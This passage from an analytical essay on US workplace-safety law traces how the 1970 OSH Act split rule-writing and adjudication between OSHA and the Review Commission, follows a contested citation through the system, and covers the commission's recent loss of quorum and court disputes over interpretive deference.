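Republicans moved to replace the committee's bill with Nixon's plan and lost by two votes. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican who had introduced the first Nixon bill in the Senate, then offered a middle course. The Secretary of Labor would write and enforce the standards, and a separate commission would judge contested cases. He gave three reasons:

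1. The procedures in his amendment would make enforcement much faster.
2. An independent panel would come closer to traditional ideas of due process than a decision by the Secretary would.
3. The Secretary could not personally review so many cases, and would have to delegate them to a panel of department officials who were not independent.

The third reason is the strongest because it directly addresses the committee's argument. If the Secretary was never going to read the files, keeping the final decision in the department would have done little to unify policy, and employers would have appeared before the prosecutor's colleagues. Still, the Secretary could have written instructions for an internal panel to follow on questions of policy. The claim about speed is the weakest. Under the final law, a citation that nobody contests within 15 working days becomes a final order without a hearing.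 This is quick, but it would have worked equally well with judges inside the Labor Department.

Senate Democrats and the administration both supported the amendment. The Senate passed the bill 83 to 3 on November 17, 1970, according to Voteview.

The Democrats had already defeated the board when they accepted the commission, so they did not strictly need it to win that vote. But their margin was thin, the House was less friendly, and Nixon could veto the bill. They seem to have given up the judging of cases to get the bill past the remaining veto points with the power to write rules intact. This fits Moe's idea of political compromise, although the senator who asked for the concession was closer to a moderate than to an enemy of the program.

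### The House and the conference

A week later the House voted the other way, adopting the Steiger substitute by 220 to 173 (Voteview, House vote 383). To save the Democratic bill, 24 members would have had to change sides. According to Mintz, the substitute by then provided for two new bodies, a board to write the standards and a separate appeals commission to judge cases. Both chambers had now voted for a separate tribunal, but they disagreed about who would write the rules.

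A conference committee from both chambers had to settle the difference. The Democratic committee chairmen had chosen its members, who were more liberal than the House as a whole. The members accepted the Senate bill almost unchanged, and their only significant concession was to give up the Secretary of Labor's power to close a plant where workers were in imminent danger. After the Labor Department announced that Nixon approved, House Republicans abandoned their plans to resist. The House accepted the conference version on December 17 by 310 to 58, according to Voteview's record of House vote 419, and Nixon signed the law on December 29.

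| Offer | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Who judges cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's bill, 1968 | Labor Department | Labor Department | Labor Department |
| Nixon's first bill, 1969 | Independent board | Labor Department | The board (MacLaury, Mintz) or the courts (Noble) |
| Senate committee's bill, 1970 | Labor Department | Labor Department | Labor Department |
| Steiger substitute as the House passed it | Independent board | Labor Department | Separate appeals commission |
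| Final law | Labor Department | Labor Department | Review Commission |

The final votes make the OSH Act look like a law that passed easily, but the votes that determined its structure were much closer. Most House members who had voted for the board were not prepared to vote against a safety law because it lacked one. At least 162 of those 220 members did not vote against the law without the board.

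### Research and the states

Besides creating the Review Commission, the final law divided responsibility by assigning research to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). *OSHA's 30th Anniversary* notes that Congress placed NIOSH in HEW rather than the Labor Department. Employers do not seem to have been the main influence on that decision. HEW's Public Health Service had studied industrial disease since 1914 and protected its role in the field. Johnson's bill had already relied on HEW for scientific material, and Nixon's bill gave it the research as well.

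NIOSH studies hazards and recommends standards. Under the *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, it must send each recommendation to the Secretary of Labor at once, and the Secretary must give "due regard" to HEW's views when deciding which standards to write first. But the Secretary does not have to adopt any of the recommendations. OSHA therefore depends on scientists whose priorities and budget it does not control, which can slow it down. The same separation makes it harder for a hostile Labor Secretary to suppress evidence of a hazard, so a union worried about future administrations might have chosen this design too.

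State governments and employers both wanted the states to enforce the law. The Chamber of Commerce and the National Safety Council, a private organization, had asked for state enforcement from the start, and every version of the bill left the states some role. A steel industry lobbyist later told Noble why employers cared: "Everyone knew that the State commissions were in bed with industry." The unions' allies had much the same opinion of the states. According to the letter Muskie put into the record, the whole country had 1,800 state safety inspectors and 2,800 game wardens.

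Under the final terms, a state may run its own program if its standards and enforcement are at least as effective as the federal ones and it provides enough money and qualified staff. OSHA can keep enforcing federal standards there for at least three years while it checks the results. If the state program later fails, OSHA must hold a hearing before withdrawing approval, and the state can then go to court, so removing a lax program is laborious. But the arrangement adds protection in a willing state, because a state that takes over must also protect its own public employees, as far as its law allows, and the federal program does not cover them.

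### Industry standards and the word "feasible"

Engineers' associations and industry groups had written voluntary safety standards for decades. Employers wanted federal rules to go no further than these "consensus standards," and Nixon's first bill required the board to adopt them wherever they existed. Muskie complained that voluntary standards were often "the lowest common denominator."

Congress directed the Secretary to adopt the existing consensus standards during the first two years, without the usual rulemaking procedure, unless a standard would not improve safety. If two standards conflicted, the Secretary had to choose the more protective one. This gave the new agency a large rulebook almost immediately, which suited the unions, but industry had helped to write the rules. The Secretary can replace them later, but must publish reasons whenever a new rule differs substantially from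 the consensus standard.

The steel and chemical industries also wanted the law to require that standards be economically feasible. The unions objected that employers could then appeal every standard and every citation on grounds of cost, and the committee rejected the proposal. At the last moment Javits inserted a looser phrase, "to the extent feasible", into the provision on toxic substances. It requires the Secretary to set the standard that best assures, as far as is feasible, that no worker suffers material impairment of health, even after a working life of exposure.

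Noble treats this as a defeat for industry and says both sides saw it that way at the time. He cites Dominick, who warned that the criteria, taken literally, could "close every business in this nation." But Dominick was an opponent, and opponents have reason to exaggerate, so his warning is weak evidence of what the law means. Noble also counts only one reference to feasibility, but the same paragraph of the law lists "the feasibility of the standards" among the things the Secretary must consider. Congress did not say whether a standard is feasible when the technology to meet it exists but a particular industry cannot afford it. An undefined limit can be almost as troublesome as a strict one for an agency that has to defend its rules in court.

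### Weak fines and no power to close a plant

The original penalties were modest. OSHA could fine an employer up to $1,000 for most violations and up to $10,000 for a willful or repeated one. A willful violation that killed a worker could bring a fine of up to $10,000, six months in prison, or both. Even Johnson's advisers had been nervous about civil penalties, and Nixon's first bill would have spared employers whose violations were not willful. On penalties, the unions got more than the administration had offered, because OSHA could fine an employer on its first visit.

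A first fine was too small to deter much. Suppose a foundry in 1971 needed a $20,000 ventilation system and had a one in ten chance of being inspected that year. If the inspector would find one ordinary violation, the expected fine was at most $100. The stronger threat was the penalty of up to $1,000 a day for failing to correct a hazard after a citation, which could reach the price of the system in 20 days. But this daily penalty does not begin while an employer contests the citation in good faith. The low fines and the separate commission together weakened enforcement, because the most effective penalty had to wait for the commission to finish.

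The unions failed to win the Secretary the power to close a plant. The committee's bill would have let the Secretary shut down all or part of a workplace where people faced imminent danger, but the conference removed this provision. An inspector who finds a hazard such as a trench about to collapse can warn the workers and the employer but cannot order anyone out. The inspector recommends action to the Secretary, who must ask a federal judge for an order. A judge can act without first notifying the employer, but an order issued without notice lasts at most five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker at risk may sue to make the Secretary seek an order.

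Labor also gave up a provision that would have let workers refuse to work near dangerous concentrations of toxic substances without losing pay. Employers called it "strike with pay". These two provisions would have let an official or the workers themselves act before a judge did. Involving a judge first is harder to justify when a danger may kill someone within the hour, though there is a fair argument for it, since a mistaken closure can cost a company far more than a $1,000 fine. A short closure followed by quick court review would have protected the employer from most of that risk.

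### The deadlines and duties on labor's side

Other parts of the law push the agency to act. The Secretary may appoint an advisory committee on a new standard, and the committee has at most 270 days to report. The Secretary then has 60 days to publish a proposal and must allow 30 days for comments. If someone asks for a hearing, the Secretary has 30 days to announce it and must decide on the rule within 60 days after the hearing ends. Even if every step takes the full time allowed, the process takes 450 days, plus the wait for the hearing and the hearing itself. In an emergency, the Secretary can issue a temporary standard at once but must replace it with a permanent one within six months.

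Workers can also press for enforcement. If they report a violation that threatens physical harm and the Secretary finds reasonable grounds for the complaint, OSHA must inspect as soon as practicable. Their representative may accompany the inspector. They can ask for an informal review if OSHA refuses to issue a citation, and they can contest the deadline for correcting a violation if they think it is too long. They cannot contest a penalty as too low, so the employer still has the broader right of appeal.

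Political uncertainty may explain these duties, since in 1970 a Republican administration was going to carry out the law the unions had backed. But the duties have a drawback even under an administration friendly to labor, because an inspector who has to answer a complaint about a minor hazard cannot spend that time at a more dangerous plant nobody has complained about. The rulemaking deadlines may give labor less than they seem to, because the section that sets them provides no penalty for missing one. By contrast, Congress expressly gave workers a right to sue in cases of imminent danger.

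The general duty of employers also became narrower than in Johnson's bill. Employers must protect workers only from "recognized hazards" that are killing or badly injuring them or will probably do so, rather than keep the whole workplace "safe and healthful". An unfamiliar chemical could fall outside this duty until somebody recognizes the danger.

### Did opponents design OSHA to fail?

Moe uses this history as evidence that business, unable to stop OSHA, imposed a fragmented structure on it. Mintz quotes an administrative law treatise by Davis and Pierce, which makes the similar but more general claim that strong opponents can ruin a program by insisting that one agency prosecute cases and another judge them. Noble reads the events almost the opposite way, arguing that the business campaign failed, that each Republican proposal conceded more than the one before, and that Nixon signed a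 law far stronger than Johnson's first bill.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the OSH Act with different things. Noble compares it with the 1968 bill, which had no worker rights and a vague procedure for writing standards, so he finds that labor gained a great deal. Moe compares it with the design its supporters wanted, which by 1970 is best recorded in the Senate committee's bill. Compared with that bill, labor lost the unified agency, the power to close plants and the right to refuse dangerous work with pay.

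The losses were not equally serious. Employers had most consistently sought to keep the Labor Department from writing the rules. Some asked for this privately in 1967, and the Chamber changed sides for it in 1969. The House voted for it, and the Senate came within two votes of doing so. If employers had won, a board of outside professionals would have decided how much lead or asbestos a worker may breathe, and the Labor Department could only have inspected for compliance with limits it thought too lax. Employers instead got the separate tribunal, which can overturn a citation but cannot write a standard. They also failed to win an exemption for construction or an explicit cost test.

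The board is also better evidence of employers' motives than the commission. Concern about biased judges is a good reason to separate judging from prosecution, but it does not explain why a different agency should write the rules, since writing a general rule does not involve deciding whether a particular employer broke it. An employer might still have sincerely believed that experts would write better rules than a department close to the unions. But Stans's memo and the lobbyist's remark about the states suggest that many employers wanted the separate bodies because they expected more lenient treatment from them.

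Mintz accepts that employers wanted to limit the Labor Department's power, but denies that disabling OSHA could have been the "exclusive motivation" for the Review Commission, since legislators and scholars had worried in good faith for decades about combining functions in one agency. As a former Labor Department lawyer who often saw the commission rule against OSHA, he had little reason to describe its origins favorably. Javits is the best example for his argument. After giving up the board, Javits left rule-writing with the Labor Department, as the unions wanted, and separated only adjudication, where the fairness argument was strongest.

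Employers were also too poorly organized in these years to plan a careful sabotage. Noble points out that no association could bargain for all of them, and that the insurance companies, which knew the most about accidents, concentrated on protecting the state workers' compensation systems. Until 1969 the Chamber mostly denied that there was a problem. It could have proposed exempting companies with good safety records, or creating joint safety committees that employers would dominate, but it proposed neither. Some of OSHA's limits also had little to do with business bargaining. The unions did not press for workers to have a say in how employers organized the work, and preferred to leave safety to the government.

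OSHA's opponents wanted a weaker agency, and in the close votes of November 1970 they won a separate tribunal and a requirement that OSHA get a judge's order to stop dangerous work. But they lost the provision they cared about most, and the unions and their allies wrote much of the rest, so it is too strong to say that the opponents designed OSHA to fail. After the law passed, the Chamber of Commerce called it "a substantial victory" for those in industry who wanted a fair and effective law, and the AFL-CIO's president called it "a long step" toward safe workplaces. Neither had much reason to admit a defeat in public, so their statements are weak evidence of who had won.

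## How a contested citation moves through the split system

Under the OSH Act, a contested case passes through two agencies before it reaches a court. Suppose an OSHA inspector visits a warehouse and finds a conveyor belt with unguarded rollers, where a loader could easily lose a hand.

### From the inspection to the notice of contest

OSHA has six months from the violation to issue a citation. The employer must post a copy near the conveyor. OSHA would probably classify this violation as serious. Under the Act, a violation is serious if there is a substantial chance that it could kill or badly injure someone, and the employer knew about the hazard or would have found it by taking reasonable care.

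OSHA can propose a fine of up to $16,550 for one serious violation. Fines for the least grave serious violations start at $7,093, before any reductions, according to a memo of May 21 that lists the current amounts (OSHA, 2026). The maximum normally rises every year with inflation, but in 2026 it stayed the same. The Department of Labor (2026) explained that the lapse in government funding in late 2025 kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October price index, and that the law allows no other way to calculate the increase.

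OSHA only proposes the fine. The Act gives the Review Commission the power to assess it, and the Commission must consider the size of the business, the gravity of the violation, and the employer's good faith and record.

The employer has 15 working days after receiving the citation to contest it. The employer can negotiate with OSHA's local office during this time, but the talks do not extend the deadline. An employer who misses the deadline generally loses the right to any review. The notice of contest goes to the Labor Department, which forwards it to the commission.

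Most inspections do not lead to a contest. OSHA completed 30,283 inspections in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, and the Review Commission (OSHRC) received 1,615 new cases, according to the commission's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026). That is about one case for every 19 inspections. Many inspections end without a citation, so the share of cited employers who contest is higher.

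### The hearing

The commission usually assigns a case to an administrative law judge about 60 days after it arrives, because the parties often ask for more time to make their first filings. If the case is simple and the proposed penalties total no more than $20,000, it can go through Simplified Proceedings, which do without most of the paperwork and the formal rules of evidence. The conveyor case would probably qualify. If the proposed penalties total $205,000 or more, a settlement judge first tries to get the parties to agree.

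OSHRC reports that in fiscal 2025 the judges finished all simplified cases within a year, 96% of conventional cases within 17 months and 91% of complex cases within 20 months. These time limits are targets, so a typical case may take much less time.

The judges closed 1,753 cases that year, but only 23, or 1.3%, after a hearing. Another 26 ended through mandatory settlement conferences. The remaining 1,704 ended without either, presumably in most cases because the parties settled or one side gave up. In a settlement, OSHA may accept a smaller fine if the employer agrees to install a guard on the conveyor next week. Because so few cases reach a hearing, the right to an independent judge affects most of them indirectly, through each side's guess about what a judge would decide.

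### Review by the commission and the courts

If the warehouse case goes to a hearing, the judge can uphold, change or throw out the citation. The ruling becomes final after 30 days unless any one of the commission's three members orders a review, which the losing side can request. The commission may then reconsider the whole case, including the facts, the penalty and the abatement date. It needs two votes to decide, so when only two members are sitting, they have to agree.

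Commission review is more common than the total caseload suggests. In fiscal 2023 the commissioners took up 16 cases for review, while the judges closed only 24 with a hearing. The two groups don't match exactly, since judges can also rule without a hearing, but a good share of the cases litigated to a judge's decision probably go on to the commission.

After the commission's final order, the employer can take the case to a federal court of appeals, and so can the Labor Department if it loses.

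| Step | Who acts | Deadline in the OSH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | OSHA | 6 months after the violation |
| Notice of contest | Employer, or workers on the abatement date only | 15 working days after the employer receives the citation |
| First decision | Administrative law judge | None |
| Call for review | Any one commissioner | 30 days after the judge's decision |
| Decision on review | At least two commissioners | None |
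| Petition to a court of appeals | Employer or Labor Department | 60 days after the final order |

The Act sets no deadline for either decision. This matters more because the employer does not have to guard the conveyor while the case goes on.

### When a contest suspends the duty to fix the hazard

If an employer contests a citation in good faith and "not solely for delay or avoidance of penalties," the abatement period under the OSH Act does not begin until the commission issues its final order. The word "solely" makes this test easy to pass, because an employer with one honest objection still gets the extra time even if it also strongly wants to delay.

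An employer who contests only the size of the fine must still fix the hazard on time, and a contest by workers does not suspend anything. An appeal to the courts does not suspend the commission's order either, unless the court orders it to be suspended. The long delay therefore comes from review by the judge and the commission.

The delay gives employers the strongest incentive to contest when the remedy is expensive, especially when it is a running cost. Suppose a case takes 17 months and the employer borrows at 8% a year. Putting off a $2,000 conveyor guard saves about $230 in interest, which would not pay for a morning of a lawyer's time. Putting off a $400,000 ventilation system saves about $45,000. If the remedy is an extra worker at $60,000 a year, the employer saves $85,000 in wages that it never has to pay.

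Without the suspension, the daily penalty for an uncorrected hazard, now up to $16,550, would exceed the extra worker's annual wages in four days.

There is a fair argument for the suspension, since an employer who installs the ventilation system and then wins the case cannot get the $400,000 back. But the rule leaves workers exposed to the hazard during the case, and they could be permanently injured. Many employers have other reasons to make the repair promptly, since another accident would be expensive and it is harder to plead ignorance of a hazard that OSHA has already described in writing. The number of contests also suggests that most employers do not find delay worth the trouble, though it does not show how many of those who contest do so to delay the repair.

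McCracken (2025), in *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows*, cites an earlier investigation of a poultry plant where a second worker was killed while the company was appealing a fine over a first death. A faster decision on the appeal might not have saved the second worker, since the two deaths may have had different causes.

### The commission without a quorum

The commission lost its quorum in April 2023, when Cynthia Attwood became its only member. It closed 17 cases in fiscal 2023, none in fiscal 2024, and one in fiscal 2025. It could close that last case because the parties settled and its staff have had authority to approve settlements since the 1970s.

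President Trump nominated Jonathan Snare in March 2025, about a month before Attwood's term was due to end. Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025) pointed out that to restore the quorum, the president would also have to renew Attwood's term or nominate others. Attwood left in late April, and the commission had no members for about six months.

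The Senate confirmed Snare on October 7, and he took office on November 3 (OSHRC, *Jonathan Snare has joined the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, 2025). His term runs until April 27, 2029 (Young and Joyce, *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, 2025). Snare had represented employers in private practice and, earlier in 2025, had served as acting Solicitor of Labor, the head of the office that argues OSHA's cases.

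Michael Doyle may fill a second seat. The Senate received his nomination on August 7, 2026, and placed it on its calendar on November 18 to await a vote, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations* (2026). The committee lists no nominee for the third seat.

Meanwhile, unresolved cases have been waiting longer. At the end of fiscal 2023, cases before the commissioners had waited an average of 12 months since a member called them up for review. Two years later, the average was 26 months, and 59% of the cases had waited more than two years. The number of cases has changed less. It was 33 in OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for March 2026* (2026), rose to 36 in April, and was still 36 in OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026).

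OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026) lists all 36 cases. In 28, the parties had finished filing their briefs and only a decision remained. Midvale Paper Box Company had waited the longest, since its case went up for review in October 2021. Another case, against the car parts maker Ajin USA, has a docket number from 2017.

Confirming Doyle would not allow the commission to decide every case. Snare is not participating in two of them, so only Doyle could vote on those, and they would have to wait for a third commissioner. In the other 34, Snare and Doyle would have to agree.

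The backlog would also last for years after the vacancies were filled. In its April 2026 budget request, the commission estimated that with a quorum it would decide 12 cases in fiscal 2027 and receive 11 new ones. At 12 a year, the 36 cases now pending would take three years to decide, even if no new ones arrived.

These 36 cases are a small fraction of OSHA's total, and the judges have kept working. A commission spokesperson said the vacancies did not directly affect the judges' work, according to Canby First's *Federal Worker-Safety Commission Has Zero Members as Case Backlog Grows*, a summary of McCracken's report. But the judges' work has not settled any of the 36 cases for the employers and injured workers involved.

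### Why one commissioner can be worse than none

One commission member can call up a case for review, but it takes two to decide it. After Snare's confirmation, the employer-side law firm Ogletree Deakins (2025) expected him to consider requests for review while the commission waited for more members.

Suppose the judge in the warehouse case rules for OSHA and orders the employer to guard the conveyor. If the commission has no members, nobody can order a review, so the ruling becomes final after 30 days and the employer must install the guard or go to a court of appeals. If the commission has one member and that member orders review, the ruling does not become final. The employer owes no fine and need not install the guard, and neither side can appeal to a court in the ordinary way without a final order. The case waits until the president appoints and the Senate confirms another commissioner.

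| Members in office | Can they call up a new case? | Can they decide it? | What happens to the judge's new ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three | Yes | Yes, with two votes | Final after 30 days, unless a member orders review |
| One | Yes | No | Final after 30 days, or frozen if the member orders review |
| None | No | No | Final after 30 days |

Losing the last member does not free the cases already under review. Those that Attwood had called up stayed frozen after Attwood left.

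Lone commissioners have used this power often. Of the 36 cases on the June 2026 list, 19 went up for review between June 2023 and April 2025, when Attwood was the only member. One of them went up on April 23, 2025, four days before Attwood's term ended. Two more went up on April 30, 2026, when Snare was the only member. Lone commissioners therefore called up at least 21 of the 36 cases when the commission could not decide them.

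A lone commissioner can have a good reason to order review. If the judge has made a serious mistake, refusing review makes the mistake final within the commission, and the 30 days will run out long before a colleague arrives. The commissioner may also reasonably expect the vacancy to be short. Attwood's first such orders came only two months after the quorum lapsed, when nobody could have known that it would still be missing more than three years later.

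But this power can lead the losing side to seek review for the sake of delay. An employer who has lost before the judge and faces an expensive repair only has to persuade one commissioner that the question deserves review, not that the judge was wrong. If the extra worker costs $60,000 a year, a three-year wait saves the employer $180,000. OSHA can also ask for review to keep a case alive after a judge throws out a citation, but it gains much less from the wait because the employer can leave the hazard in place in the meantime.

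### Whether a president can dismiss the commissioners

All the vacancies so far came from expired terms. Until 2026 the OSH Act seemed to protect sitting commissioners, because it allows the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) provision that listed the same three grounds.

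President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, telling them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim they had neglected their duties. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a six-justice majority, held that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. In the Court's view, the FTC plainly exercises that power because it writes binding rules, investigates businesses, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court.

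The Review Commission does only one of these things. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of "non-Article III courts", which Congress sets up outside the regular judiciary and whose judges lack life tenure. The Congressional Research Service gives the Tax Court as an example. A commissioner could argue that the Review Commission does much the same work, because it judges disputes between employers and the government's safety inspectors, as the Tax Court does between taxpayers and the IRS.

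The opposing argument is probably stronger. Congress called the Review Commission an agency rather than a court, and it imposes penalties on private companies under a federal statute. The majority said an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Justice Sotomayor asked in dissent why even the non-Article III courts would escape this reasoning. The Court has not ruled on the Review Commission, but a president who dismissed a commissioner would now have a good chance of winning in court.

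So far, a president who dislikes the commission's decisions has had to wait for terms to expire and then leave the seats empty. With the power to dismiss members, a president could stop a two-member commission by firing one of them, leaving it without a quorum. In May 2026 the administration fired a member of the separate mine safety commission, which put that body on course to lose its quorum in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). The Senate can also prevent a quorum on its own by refusing to confirm nominees, as the Congressional Research Service observes.

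### Design flaw or later neglect

The best evidence for neglect is that the commission was still deciding cases under the same law in early 2023. The gap has also lasted through parts of a Democratic and a Republican administration, which makes a deliberate plan by OSHA's opponents less likely. Leaving the seats empty does a president little political harm, because few voters have heard of the commission. When the Secretary of Labor resigned in 2026, the Senate confirmed a successor on September 30, 79 days after receiving the nomination. By contrast, President Trump took more than 15 months to nominate somebody for Attwood's seat.

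But the comparison with the Secretary also shows a weakness in the design. Federal law lets an acting official fill in when a Secretary leaves, but not when a seat on an independent commission is empty. If the Labor Department judged its own cases, as the Senate committee proposed in 1970, an acting Secretary could decide the conveyor case without waiting for a replacement. The split system gave the final decision to a commission that needs two of its three members to act, and whose members must leave when their terms end even if nobody has replaced them.

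The problem is not entirely new. AllGov's *Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission (OSHRC)*, an undated profile, mentions concern that vacancies and absences were slowing the commission's work. Canby First reports that McCracken's analysis found the average review time had risen from under 18 months in 2015 to more than two years, while the number of cases fell by more than half. A heavier caseload cannot explain the delay. More complex cases may explain some of it, as the commission suggests, but not a year with no decisions.

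An unfilled seat can leave a worker beside an unguarded machine for years because the quorum rule and the rule that one member can order review are combined with the suspension of abatement. A quorum of two out of three is ordinary, and a senator could support it without wishing OSHA harm. Letting one member order review is harmless when the other seats are full. None of this shows that employers in 1970 foresaw the trouble.

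Congress could limit that damage without ending the split. It could let members stay until their successors arrive, as it does for some other commissions. It could make the judge's ruling final if the commission has not decided within a year. Or it could require the employer to fix the hazard once the judge rules for OSHA, and let the employer ask the commission or a court for more time. The last change would protect workers best, because it would help them even when the commission had all its members but was slow. The employer would still get a hearing with an independent judge before having to fix anything.

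## Disputes over who decides what OSHA's rules mean

The OSH Act does not specify whose reading of a rule wins when OSHA and the Review Commission disagree. Suppose a rule requires a "guard" on every conveyor, and a warehouse has hung a warning chain in front of the rollers. OSHA decides that a chain is not a guard and issues a citation, but two commissioners disagree and throw it out. Other employers now have two conflicting official answers. They can pay for steel guards, or hang a chain and hope the courts accept the Commission's view.

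From the mid-1970s to 1991 the two agencies fought over this question and two related ones. According to Mintz, OSHA's side won all three.

### Whether the Commission may defend its rulings

The Commission wanted to defend its own rulings when the losing side appealed, as the Federal Trade Commission and the National Labor Relations Board do, but the Labor Department objected. The employer in the conveyor case would also defend the ruling, but it might settle or win on a narrow point, while the Commission would want to preserve its interpretation of the rule.

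At first, several federal courts of appeals sided with the Commission, relying on a remark by Senator Javits that compared its authority to that of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit disagreed in 1980. It thought Javits had meant only that the two bodies would hold similar hearings. An earlier bill that Javits introduced would have had the Attorney General represent an independent board whenever the Labor Department challenged it in court. The Third Circuit considered it critical that Javits left this provision out of the amendment that became law.

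Two years later the D.C. Circuit compared the Commission to a trial court, which has no stake in the outcome and does not defend its decisions on appeal. The court also found that appeals would still have a party on each side. If the Commission upholds a citation, the employer can appeal and OSHA defends the citation. If the Commission throws the citation out, OSHA or the workers can appeal and the employer defends the ruling. Most appeals courts came to agree, and the Commission stopped arguing otherwise.

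In the D.C. Circuit's case, the court let a union appeal although OSHA had not. Workers who have joined a case can therefore continue it after OSHA loses. The second dispute was about whether they can continue a case that OSHA has dropped.

### Whether the Commission may stop OSHA from dropping a case

OSHA cited the Cuyahoga Valley Railway on February 27, 1976, according to the Justice Department's later petition to the Supreme Court. The company contested the citation, and its workers' union joined the case. At the hearing, the Labor Department asked to withdraw the citation because federal railroad regulators, not OSHA, had authority over the conditions. The judge agreed, over the union's objection. The Commission took up the case and in 1982 sent it back for the judge to consider the union's arguments.

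The Sixth Circuit upheld the Commission in 1984, reasoning that the case was too far along for OSHA to end it alone. Similarly, in an ordinary civil lawsuit, a plaintiff who wants to drop the case after the defendant has answered generally needs the other parties' agreement or the judge's permission.

In *Cuyahoga Valley Railway Co. v. United Transportation Union* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without hearing oral argument, and three justices dissented from deciding the case that way. Eight other appeals courts had already ruled for the Secretary of Labor. The majority held that only the Secretary can decide to issue a citation, and that the power to withdraw or settle one comes with it. It also thought that review by the Commission would discourage settlements. Its last and most persuasive reason was that a Commission able to keep a prosecution alive would be both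 prosecutor and judge, the combination Congress had created it to prevent.

The Commission had already given up the power in rulings in June 1984. Commissioner Cleary dissented from one of them, arguing that a union that had joined a case should be able to object to its withdrawal (OSHRC, 1984). The Commission let OSHA withdraw the railway's citation on March 21, 1986, in *Secretary of Labor v. Cuyahoga Valley Railway Company* (OSHRC, 1986). The case had lasted ten years, and no judge had ruled on whether the workers were in danger.

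The decision gives OSHA firm control over its own cases, but leaves workers with little recourse if a lenient administration drops a citation. It also did not settle exactly where OSHA's power to prosecute ends and the Commission's power to judge begins. In 1993 the Third Circuit let the Commission reduce a violation, after a hearing, to one too minor to penalize, although OSHA and the union had argued that this amounted to dismissing the charge.

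### The Administrative Conference's advice

By 1986 the courts were also divided over which agency's reading of a rule to follow. ACUS studied the split design that year and could not say whether it was fairer. It recommended that, when writing such a law, Congress name the agency responsible for policy and tell the courts to look to that agency for authoritative readings. It also recommended that Congress settle in advance who controls litigation and settlements.

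ACUS recommended that the judging agency accept the rule-writing agency's interpretation of a disputed rule unless it was arbitrary or unlawful. In return, the rule-writing agency should make its interpretations public beforehand as far as practical. This would make the arrangement less unfair to employers, since a warehouse owner who already knows that OSHA does not count a chain as a guard can install a proper one before the inspector comes.

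### Martin v. OSHRC and the loose respirators

The Supreme Court took up the question in 1991, in a case that began when an inspector found that CF&I Steel had given 28 workers respirators that failed a tightness test. Some of the workers had breathed more than the permitted amount of coke oven fumes, which can cause cancer. OSHA proposed a $10,000 penalty under a rule requiring a "respiratory protection program". The Commission threw out the citation in 1986 because it read that rule as requiring only training in how to use respirators. A separate rule required respirators to fit, and the inspector admitted that he might have cited the wrong one.

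The Tenth Circuit found the rules ambiguous and accepted the Commission's reading because it was reasonable, without asking whether OSHA's was reasonable too. Of the other appeals courts that had considered which agency's reading to accept, three deferred to OSHA and three to the Commission.

In *Martin v. OSHRC*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that when the Secretary of Labor and the Commission interpret a rule differently and both readings are reasonable, courts should defer to the Secretary. The Secretary writes the rules, and so is better placed to know their purpose. OSHA also deals with many more workplaces than the Commission, which hears only contested cases. In 1970, Congress had rejected a separate board to write the rules because it wanted one official to be accountable for the program. That rejection deprived employers who had fought for the board of a strong argument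 for letting someone other than the Secretary interpret the rules.

CF&I answered that Congress had created the Commission to protect employers from biased prosecutors, who might stretch a rule to win a case. The Court thought this worry overstated. The Commission would still find the facts, and could reject the prosecutors' reading of a rule if it was unreasonable or did not fit the text. Letting the Commission substitute its own reasonable reading would protect employers only slightly more, and would leave nobody clearly responsible for policy.

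This reply is convincing when OSHA has already published its interpretation, but less so when an employer first learns of it from a citation. The Court allowed deference to OSHA even then, though it said the lack of warning could count against the agency. It also limited its ruling to the OSH Act and left the lower court to decide whether OSHA's reading of the respirator rule was reasonable.

The Commission could still reject interpretations it found unreasonable. In 1997, for example, it rejected OSHA's view that a rule requiring employers to provide protective equipment also required them to pay for it.

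### How Congress handled the same problem in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces air safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and by the 1980s it also judged cases in which the FAA tried to revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate. To impose a fine, the government had to sue in federal court until 1987, when Congress experimented with letting the FAA impose penalties of up to $50,000 through its own hearings. In 1992 Congress considered moving all the penalty hearings to the NTSB.

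Mintz reports that the House committee found no evidence that the FAA had judged cases unfairly, and refused to reorganize the system on the basis of perceptions alone. The committee also quoted a warning that companies accused of violations benefit financially from "the most cumbersome procedural requirements possible". But it saw a real conflict of interest in cases against pilots, because the FAA employs the air traffic controllers and might have to pay damages if a pilot blamed a controller for an accident. Congress therefore moved penalty cases against pilots, flight engineers, mechanics and repair workers to the NTSB and left the rest with the FAA.

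The 1992 law made the NTSB "bound by all validly adopted interpretations" of the FAA's laws and rules, and by publicly available written policy guidance, unless they were arbitrary or unlawful. This requirement was very close to the 1986 recommendation.

Congress had a more specific reason for the split in aviation than Javits had for OSHA's in 1970. OSHA does not run warehouses, so it has no comparable financial stake in blaming the employer. The aviation law shows that a legislature can give defendants an independent judge without leaving two agencies to compete over policy.

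### Arcadian and the 87 penalties

The Commission did not fully accept its smaller role. On July 28, 1992, a reactor exploded at Arcadian Corporation's fertilizer plant in Louisiana and threw its 19,000-pound steel head 500 feet. Seven people were hurt, three of them employees, according to OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Arcadian Corporation* (1995). OSHA alleged that the company had known about leaks and kept the reactor running. No specific standard covered the accident, so OSHA relied on the Act's general duty clause.

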